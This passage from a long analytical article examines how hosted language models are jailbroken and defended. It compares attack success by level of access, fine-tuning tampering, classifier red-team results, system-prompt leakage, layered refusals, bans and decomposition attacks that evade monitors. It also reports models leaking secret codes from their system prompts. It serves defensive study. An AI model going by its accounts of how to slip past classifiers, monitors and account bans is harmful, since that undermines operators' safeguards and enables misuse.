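| Local access to the model | AutoDAN | 50 steps | 60.9% |
| Gradients | COLD-Attack | 100 steps | 27.8% |
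| Gradients | GCG | 500 steps | 8.2% |

The most successful attack used only the models' outputs. GCG, the best-known gradient attack, did worse than no attack, because it stopped the models from answering many requests that they would otherwise have answered.

This can't mean that seeing the weights makes an attacker weaker. Anyone who has the weights can ignore them and run GPTFUZZER. In symbols, if B is the set of attacks that need only outputs and W is the set available to someone with the weights, then B is contained in W, so

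best success in W ≥ best success in B.

The table compares particular published attacks, and some of them make poor use of access to the weights. Gradients describe the effect of tiny, continuous changes, but text changes a whole token at a time, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable for this reason and generally recommends methods that work directly on text. Those methods can also use a second language model, which has already learned a lot about how people phrase and rephrase requests.

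Gradient attacks also need a lot of computation. GCG usually takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each, or 256,000 queries in all. Hong and colleagues kept the 500 steps but tried only one candidate at each, so their 8.2% is probably due more to the reduced number of candidates than to the use of gradients. In another attack, PAIR, a second model revises prompts using only the target's answers. Robey (2024) reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak, while GCG needed specialised hardware and usually ran for much longer.

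With a large budget, gradient attacks can do almost as well as attacks that don't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues attacked a model protected by a specially optimised safety prompt. A gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests, and an attack that learned from how its earlier attempts scored succeeded on 98%. Because both succeeded on nearly every request, the test can't show which would do better against a stronger target.

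The results for individual models give a rough estimate of how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Among the 16 attacks that need only the model's outputs, GPTFUZZER was the best on each of the five models, with an average success rate of 84.6%. An attacker with the weights could have picked the best of all 20 attacks for each model and averaged 90.6%, six percentage points more. A gradient attack with more compute might have widened the difference. But choosing from 20 attacks instead of 16 gives a slightly better result by luck alone.

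Park and colleagues found that access had a much larger effect. They tested one attack at each level of access on seven open models with 50 requests, leaving every attack on its default settings.

| Model | Outputs only (PAIR) | Token probabilities (LAA) | White-box (AutoDAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
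| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |
| Average | 10% | 69% | 35% |

Token probabilities seem extremely valuable to attackers, since the attack that used them did best on six of the seven models. The comparison is uneven, though, because the default settings give the three attacks different budgets and the outputs-only attack relied on GPT-3.5, now a very weak assistant. The seventh model, Llama 2 7B, isn't a firm exception. When the team gave it an ordinary system prompt describing a conscientious personality, the same token-probability attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%.

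Chen and colleagues ran the same three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found the opposite order of success rates. The outputs-only attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 4% in the table above. The token-probability attack succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 90%, and AutoDAN 40%, compared with 54%. The two teams used different requests and judges, and perhaps different settings. They also label the attacks differently, with Chen and colleagues classing AutoDAN as grey-box.

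*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that unequal budgets are a problem even when comparing black-box attacks with each other. The problem is bigger when comparing attacks with different levels of access, because one attack's budget is measured in queries to a service and another's in steps on the attacker's own hardware. The published tests therefore don't support a reliable figure for how much seeing the weights helps prompt attacks on an unaltered model. It could help by a few points or by many, depending on the model and on how good the outputs-only attack is.

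People who see only a model's outputs can also attack it very effectively. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 participants beat every defence in the scenarios they faced. A fixed set of known attacks beat none of those defences.

### Seeing the weights and changing them

The evidence is much clearer for attackers who change the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to forget dangerous biology, 64 made for the study and one from another team. It used five kinds of prompt attack, two of them guided by gradients, and six attacks that altered the weights or activations. Success meant recovering the lost knowledge, as measured by a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

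The original model scored 70%. The version that best combined forgetting with general usefulness scored 26%. The best prompt attack raised that score only to 28%, while the best alteration raised it to 66%. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI also supplied a private set of prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 versions.

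The gradient-guided prompt attacks in this experiment had full access to the weights and still recovered very little. So this kind of protection depended on whether the attacker could change the model. However, all 65 versions derive from one small model from 2024, and restoring knowledge isn't the same as overcoming a refusal. In a smaller trial with nine versions of the same model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning also tended to work better than prompt attacks.

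An operator can rule out these alterations by hiding the weights and offering no fine-tuning. This is probably the largest benefit of hiding the weights, and it doesn't depend on whether gradient attacks improve.

### Why providers limit token probabilities

A provider can hide a model's weights and still give customers some of what the model computes, such as token probabilities. These have legitimate uses, like checking how confident the model is in a classification. But some providers don't return them, and others return them only for a short list of the most likely tokens.

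The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words reveal something about its weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to reconstruct one layer of each of two older OpenAI models whose weights the company had never released. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. Full probabilities also make it easier to train a copy of the model, because they carry more information than the chosen words do.

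The limits also help against jailbreaks, although theft seems to have been the main worry. They make it harder for an attacker to compare two refused prompts. An attacker can still estimate a probability by asking repeatedly, but in the earlier example this takes more than 20,000 requests for each wording instead of one. Withholding probabilities therefore works best alongside a cap on suspicious requests. By itself it only makes the search slower and more expensive, and it does nothing against attacks such as GPTFUZZER that do not need the probabilities.

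### Practising on open models

An attacker who can't see a hosted model's weights can develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the hosted one. If the attack transfers, most of the search has happened on the attacker's own computer. The operator may receive only the final request, and its rate limits and bans can't stop the attempts that came before it.

Transfer is plausible because models learn from similar text and developers train them to refuse in similar ways. The averages that Hong and colleagues report give this some support. The 16 black-box attacks rank in nearly the same order on the open models as on the models reached through an interface when ranked by how many new harmful answers they produced, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Six of the seven best attacks on the open models were also among the seven best on the other group. An attacker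 could therefore learn a lot about which methods to use without sending any requests to the hosted services.

An attack method can transfer to another model even when a finished prompt does not. Several of the attacks, however, use fixed templates and need only one query to the target. One of them succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 68% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Whoever wrote such a template may have spent a long time testing it elsewhere, which the query count doesn't include.

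Newer models seem to resist ready-made attacks better. On GPT-5.2, most of the fixed transformations had almost no success, while GPTFUZZER, which adapts to the target's answers, reached a 42% success rate with at most ten queries. To adapt an attack to GPT-5.2, an attacker has to send it queries, which the operator can count. If this pattern holds for other new models, better training makes practicing attacks in private less useful and limiting queries more useful.

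Practice on an open model also can't fully prepare an attacker for filters that exist only on the operator's servers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, including text from an earlier gradient search. That text barely affected the models' abilities, but it wasn't among the attacks that reliably got past the company's classifiers.

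### Changing weights through a hosted service

When a provider offers fine-tuning of a hosted model, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. Such a model needs some tamper resistance as well as prompt robustness, even though its weights stay hidden.

In the best-known demonstration, a 2023 experiment cited by Che and colleagues, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. GPT-3.5's weights have never been public, so keeping them secret did not prevent this attack. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the customer didn't intend it to, so a provider that only screens the uploaded examples for harmful content may miss some of the damage.

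The attacks involve little training by commercial standards. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. A size limit strict enough to prevent training on that scale would also block many honest customers, who need at least as much.

Hosted fine-tuning is still less dangerous than letting people download the weights, because the provider controls the process. It can check who the customer is, inspect the training examples, test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, apply the same classifiers it uses with the original model, and delete the fine-tuned model. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights to remove refusals faces none of these safeguards. The GPT-3.5 result shows how easily fine-tuning can undo refusals, but not how often an attacker would succeed against a current service that uses them all.

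### What a jailbroken model can still do

An attacker who has got past a hosted model's protections may not have the full use of it. Many jailbreaks disguise a request or surround it with long instructions, and a model that spends effort on the disguise may answer the question badly. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a model gets a share A of test questions right in normal use and a share J under a jailbreak,

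tax = (A − J) / A.

A model that falls from 60% to 40% has lost a third of its performance.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much performance five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. They asked harmless science questions, mostly in biology, from five existing tests, because with dangerous questions they could not have told refusal from inability. They tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%.

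More capable models seem to do better mainly because they can work out the disguise. Opus 4.5, for example, could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The small open models that failed to follow disguised requests fit this pattern. Failing to decode a request protects a weak model by accident, and that protection fades as models improve unless better training replaces it.

The performance loss also varies by task. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered performance by 12% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts about biology and by 22% on one that requires long reasoning. Longer jailbreaks generally lowered it more than short ones. In a preliminary trial on one task that the model carried out as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks. Someone who wants a model to complete a whole project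 may therefore face a much larger performance loss than someone who wants one question answered, but the trial is thin evidence because it covered a single task and only some of the attacks.

The average over 28 attacks also shouldn't reassure an operator, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers and an attacker would choose one that does. The strongest attack in the study got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. An earlier study by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues summarise, found a similar range on older models: some attacks removed more than 90% of a model's usefulness, while fine-tuning removed almost none.

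Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a frontier model is safe. The study covers one company's models and assumes that losses in performance on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, but a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, which supports the advice. For questions like these, an attacker would do better by jailbreaking the stronger model than with unrestricted use of the weaker one.

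## How much do the operator's filters add, and does secrecy help?

Even a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact is useless to an attacker if a filter blocks the request or the answer. Input classifiers read only the request, and output classifiers, in the strict sense, read only the answer. An exchange classifier reads both together, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless by itself.

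Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter on answers has to act before the answer is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The service cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold. Cutting the answer off also depends on the surrounding software. In one of the paper's tests, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

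Lowering the filter's threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter blocks 95% of attacks and 0.38% of harmless requests. It will block 95 attacks and about 3,800 harmless requests, so nearly 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. An operator therefore has to keep the rate of false alarms very low and accept the attacks that get through as a result.

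### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are named after a constitution, a written list of rules that describes allowed and forbidden content. For instance, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Language models use the rules to write many example requests and answers, translate and reword these examples, and imitate known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the filters on the results. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

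The first prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues report that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat website, far too much for a commercial product.

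A later version was much more practical. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, gives the results. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. It held for five days, but in the last two, four people got detailed answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal.

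The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that separate classifiers for requests and answers can miss attacks, because a request and its answer can each look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much two such attacks reduce the model's performance. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, which are relative losses, or jailbreak taxes, of 56% and 34%. The difference suggests that attackers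 could find other methods that reduce performance less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, but this needed 50% more computation. To reduce the cost, the company now screens everything with a cheap first stage and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second one. In the final design the first stage is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w·a + b).

Here a is the list of activations that the model produces as it works, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

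The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system averages the two scores. This works better than combining two language-model classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

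| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. If the older pair of classifiers adds roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

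The final system reduced refusals by less than a comparison with the original suggests. Anthropic ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its refusal rate was 0.05%, down from the original 0.38%. But the older pair in this comparison was already down to 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but thin. In about 1,736 hours, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system and only one serious weakness, which took 30 hours. But if the new system had the same rate of weaknesses as the older pair, a test of 198,000 attempts would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models, the questions and the rewards also changed between tests. The people who join such programmes don't represent the strongest attackers either. They found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage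 system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### How much of the resistance lies outside the weights?

Sharma and colleagues measured attack success with and without several of the protections, so their results cover most of the four cases in the comparison that separates the effects of a model's training from those of its operator's safeguards.

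| Protections | Prompts from the first human test | Machine-generated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | Close to 100% |
| Safety training | 14% | 86% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | Not given |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The top right figure is close to 100% by design, because the team discarded prompts that didn't work on a model without safety training.

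In both columns, adding classifiers to a safety-trained model accounts for roughly 85% of the total reduction. This may overstate the classifiers' share. Neither column includes a model with classifiers but no safety training, so we can't tell how much the classifiers would achieve alone or how much training would add to them.

The choice of prompts also makes safety training look weak. People wrote the prompts in the first column to get past a strict filter, often by making the question milder. This probably explains why even the model with no protections gave sufficiently harmful answers to only 16% of them. The prompts in the second column use many of the best techniques for defeating trained refusals, so a high success rate against training alone is unsurprising.

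Even without classifiers or a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1's training stopped most plainly harmful requests from people who simply asked. Against a prepared attacker, though, most of the resistance on topics the filters cover seems to come from outside the weights, at least for the 2024 models in these tests. On other topics, nearly all the resistance has to come from the weights. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's experience that jailbreaks for biological misuse take far longer to find than those for other harmful requests.

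### What a hidden system prompt can protect

Operators also protect their services by keeping things secret, most commonly the system prompt. A system prompt can improve a model's behaviour without being secret. The one on the claude.ai website makes harmful responses rarer, and it doesn't need to be hidden from users to do so. xAI has published the system prompt for its Grok model.

Operators can't rely on a system prompt to keep a secret or enforce a rule against a determined user. The model receives the operator's instructions and the user's text as one stream of tokens, and only training teaches it to give the operator priority. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested secrecy on 363 models available through OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. They put a random 16-character code in each system prompt and told the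 model never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided for most of the test by a researcher, recovered the code from 296 models, or 86% of the 346 that could be tested.

Each recovery shows that a model followed a user's request over its operator's instruction at least once. It doesn't show that the model would reveal something it recognised as a password, or help with a weapon. The 50 models that didn't reveal the code might have done so under different attacks. Serpa and colleagues cite a larger 2025 study of real products, in which Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

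Recovering the exact wording of a company's prompt is harder. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports success on all 41 commercial models tested, but it counted an attempt as successful if different ways of asking produced similar descriptions. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were word for word, and 68% were loose paraphrases with little beyond general principles. Similar descriptions can also be wrong, because a model may consistently repeat something false that it picked up in training, and 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer.

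Their tests with known prompts are more informative. On four frontier models, the recovered text scored 0.72 on average for similarity in meaning to the true prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. Telling the model not to reveal its instructions lowered this only to 0.68, and a detailed warning about known kinds of attack lowered it to 0.59. Token probabilities also help attackers recover prompts, which gives providers another reason to limit access to them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities more fully than earlier methods and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

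A leaked prompt usually reveals more about how a product works than about how to misuse it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 leaked, reconstructed or published prompts from 62 companies. By its rough classification, 58% of the words covered tools and protocols and about 5% covered safety policy. But Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn from even a short safety passage which exceptions a model allows.

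Operators should therefore write system prompts expecting users to read them, and shouldn't rely on those prompts to enforce limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model to follow instructions eventually failed against an attacker who adapted. The paper recommends enforcing limits in ordinary code. If a bank's software rejects any transfer above $500, for example, a customer who talks the bank's chatbot into approving $5,000 still can't move the money.

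### What refusals should reveal

Refusals can also give away information. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *STACK* that a staged attack on a layered pipeline they had built succeeded on 71% of requests, while an earlier black-box method succeeded on none. Without access to the target pipeline, the staged attack succeeded on 33%. Their pipeline used small open models and lacked the specialised training behind Anthropic's classifiers, so these rates don't tell us how a commercial service would do. However, the team let the pipeline refuse 15% of harmless requests, which gave it an advantage over a commercial service.

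The higher rate depended on knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt. Suppose three layers each independently stop 99% of attempts. Getting past all three by luck takes about a million attempts on average. If each refusal reveals which layer it came from, an attacker may be able to work on the layers one at a time, with about 100 attempts for each.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise operators to make all refusals look alike, whether they come from a filter or from the model. Response times should match too, which may mean running a request through every layer even after one has blocked it. They also advise against publishing the filter models or close relatives of them, because attackers can practise on them. A drawback of uniform refusals is that honest users can't tell whether an overcautious filter blocked their request or the model itself refused it.

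### Should the filters be secret?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Only the key should need to be secret because it is short and quick to replace, while a design is much harder to replace and many people have to know it.

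Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, support the case against secrecy with a game-theoretic model. Hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Well-meaning hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit it. The chance that hacker i is the first to find a flaw is

p_i = w(s_i) / Σ_j w(s_j),

where s is a hacker's skill, w is a weight that rises with skill, and the sum covers everyone searching that system. Searching an open system is free, but searching a closed one has a cost.

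That cost deters well-meaning hackers more than malicious ones. If it amounts to $5,000 of a person's time, someone who expects a $2,000 reward for reporting a flaw will stay away, but a criminal who expects $50,000 won't. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no hacker would gain by changing plans. They assume that malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw and that at least some well-meaning ones can search open systems for free.

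The model only partly fits language models, because it assumes the owner can fix a flaw that a well-meaning hacker finds, while fixing one jailbreak leaves others to find. Park and Park also count welcoming and paying outside testers as openness. Anthropic kept its classifiers private and left some details out of its paper for security, but it explained the architecture to its testers and offered them rewards. It probably got much of the benefit of openness without publishing the classifiers.

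A filter also has nothing that corresponds to a key. A good cipher stays secure even when an enemy knows its design, because the design doesn't help anyone guess the key. Nobody knows how to build a filter that meets this standard, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, so operators who required it would have no filters. Anyone who has a copy of a filter can search in private for requests it misses. Hiding the filter doesn't fully solve this problem, since Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that outsiders can approximate a hidden filter's rules from its visible decisions.

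Defenders of secrecy can reply that a filter can be useful without guaranteeing anything. ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, argues that vulnerabilities will always exist, so defenders should aim to make attacks difficult, expensive and risky. An undisclosed filter that keeps changing does this by forcing attackers to search for a way past it on the operator's service, and to start again after each change.

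Some evidence suggests that defences work better when they change. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard, a filter published by Meta, blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds it hadn't been trained on. A filter that learned from new attacks was blocking all of them after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter at the security company Sangfor Technologies that adapts to new threats in hours instead of weeks. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment in which answering each request with a randomly chosen model cut attack success from 37.5% to 0%. The random choice works a little like a key, because an attacker who knows the whole design still can't predict which model will answer.

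These results support updating a filter more than keeping it secret, because an operator could update a public filter just as often. Secrecy adds to the benefit of updating by keeping attackers from practising on a copy and from seeing what has changed.

The value of each change depends on how attackers search. Suppose it takes an attacker T hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the operator changes the filter every U hours in a way that breaks every jailbreak found so far. If the attacker tries things at random and learns nothing from failure, the changes don't delay the first success at all. They do limit how long it lasts. The share of the time that the attacker has a working jailbreak is

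1 − (T/U)(1 − e^(−U/T)).

With T at 30 hours and U at 24, this is about 31%, whereas an attacker facing a fixed filter could keep using the first jailbreak indefinitely. Attackers who learn from failure lose more, because a change can also make their earlier findings useless. But an update that leaves the old weakness in place doesn't set them back, and an operator can't assume that attackers haven't worked out the design. The safest way to measure a filter is to test it against people who know how it works, and to treat any further delay from secrecy as a bonus.

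## How much do monitoring, bans and quick repairs contribute?

A filter checks one exchange at a time, so an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. An operator can make this harder by looking at many requests together. It can count how often each account triggers a filter, look for accounts that share a payment card or network address, search its logs, ask for identification and close accounts. It can also repair weaknesses that attackers have found and limit its riskiest functions to vetted customers.

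### Spotting an attack from its pattern of requests

In 2020, before chatbots were common, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed this kind of defence for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker who sees only the labels usually has to send many slightly different versions of one picture, so the defence stored past queries and looked for suspiciously similar ones. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to such defences could still defeat them.

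*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers and applies the idea to individual users of language models. It tests how well a detector recognises harmful questions that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts. The detector's score, the AUC, is the chance that it rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

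Llama Guard scored 0.60 when it judged one request at a time, and 0.76 after further training on examples of the same attack. Showing it each user's most suspicious past requests together raised its score only to 0.79. The same extra context raised the score of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86.

A score of 0.86 is good enough to help decide whose logs a human reviewer should read first, but far too low for automatic bans on a service with millions of honest users. False alarms also rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic.

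### How many accounts would an attack need?

Bans are most useful against attacks that need many attempts and trigger the filters along the way. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that an automated search got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers after about 660,000 queries, which cost $330. The search used accounts exempt from bans, and the paper recommends monitoring across requests.

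Suppose, hypothetically, that someone had to run a search of this size on ordinary accounts. If the classifiers flag half the queries and the operator closes an account after 50 flags, the search produces 330,000 flags and uses up 6,600 accounts. In general,

accounts needed ≈ Q × f / k,

where Q is the number of queries, f is the share that the classifiers flag, and k is the number of flags that closes an account. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its flag rates and closure rules are invented.

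| Hypothetical case | Queries | Share flagged | Flags before closure | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 660,000 | 50% | 50 | 6,600 |
| Classifiers flag less | 660,000 | 5% | 50 | 660 |
| Operator is stricter | 660,000 | 50% | 5 | 66,000 |
| Operator is more lenient | 660,000 | 50% | 500 | 660 |
| Search is more efficient | 66,000 | 50% | 50 | 660 |
| Attack needs few queries | 274 | 50% | 50 | 3 |
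| Attack needs very few queries | 10 | 50% | 50 | 1 |

How much protection bans provide depends on the price of a new account. At $1 each, the 6,600 accounts cost the attacker 20 times as much as the queries. If each account requires a new phone number and payment card and costs $10, they cost 200 times as much. If a program can open accounts for free, bans add little except delay.

Linking accounts affects the estimate even more than a stricter closure rule does. If the operator could recognise the attacker behind every new account, the search would end for good after about 100 queries, when the attacker reached 50 flags. Real operators can link some of an attacker's accounts but not all of them. The estimate also assumes that the operator only closes accounts. In practice, closing thousands of accounts that had sent similar requests would probably lead the operator to investigate and change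 its classifiers, which could undo much of the attacker's progress.

The bottom two rows show why bans do little against an attack that needs few queries. In the tests described earlier, a combined sampling attack usually beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 274 attempts, and GPTFUZZER often beat GPT-5.2 within ten. An attacker who makes ten queries can't reach 50 flags even if the classifiers flag all ten.

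Bans also work mainly while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers doesn't raise a flag, so someone who buys or copies a finished one may never get enough flags to be banned. The operator then has to find the misuse some other way, for instance by searching its logs once it learns what the jailbreak looks like.

A stricter closure rule would catch more of these people, but it would also close more honest customers' accounts. Suppose the classifiers flag 0.05% of an ordinary customer's requests, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers refused in testing. Suppose they also flag 2% of a security researcher's requests, because the researcher's work resembles an attack. With a lifetime limit of 50 flags, the researcher would lose the account after about 2,500 requests without doing anything wrong. Operators therefore need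 to count flags over a limited period, or as a share of a customer's requests.

A limit of three flags in 100 requests would avoid the lifetime problem but would still close some accounts wrongly. If flags are independent, an ordinary customer would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching the limit in any given 100 requests, and the researcher would have about a 1 in 3 chance. A service with ten million ordinary customers would wrongly close about 200 of their accounts each time they all sent another 100 requests. Warnings, human review and appeals can correct some of these mistakes, but they also give attackers more time.

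### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

Counting flags doesn't help when the requests look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, questions that plenty of people ask for ordinary reasons.

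Splitting up a task can also work better than a jailbreak on a well-guarded model. In the same paper's tests on 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions, asking GPT-5 directly produced the right answer 1.3% of the time, and the best of four jailbreaks did so 18.7% of the time. Splitting the questions into parts and having a weak open model combine the answers produced the right answer 50.6% of the time. Lucky guesses account for some of the right answers. Each attack could call GPT-5 at most twelve times per question, again too few to reach a limit of 50 flags.

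A monitor that reads a whole conversation has a better chance of recognising the larger task, but it also has to do so in time to prevent harm, for example before an agent sends stolen data to someone. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated transcripts of AI agents. They counted a warning as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful split-up tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 configurations were poor at warning in time.

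The scoring was also lenient by commercial standards, since Pramod and colleagues let a monitor flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, 200 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers. An operator could tolerate more flags than refusals if a flag only led to a review, but nobody can review a tenth of a large service's traffic by hand.

If an attacker splits a harmful task across several accounts, the operator has to compare conversations from different accounts to detect it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine the suspicious groups. In simulated traffic, it caught split-up cyber misuse about 30% earlier than a monitor that looked at each conversation alone, with almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests.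 It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them on several accounts.

The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The main simulations had only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the ratio on a real service is probably much higher. Still, this kind of comparison has worked outside a laboratory. In 2025 Anthropic uncovered a campaign against about thirty organisations by combining evidence from separate sessions, although the attacks had already begun.

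Better monitoring has limits. To an operator that sees only the requests, three strangers who each ask one harmless question can look exactly like one person using three accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if attackers can use accounts the operator can't link and can keep retrying, no monitor of requests can reliably stop them while rarely blocking honest users. The operator needs further evidence or control, such as reliable identity checks, a real cost for each new account, or influence over how people use the answers.

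The same difficulty arises when someone divides a task between providers. Each provider sees only its own part, and a ban at one has no effect at the others. Providers could share warnings about known attackers, but comparing all their customers' requests would mean sharing a lot of private data about people who have done nothing wrong.

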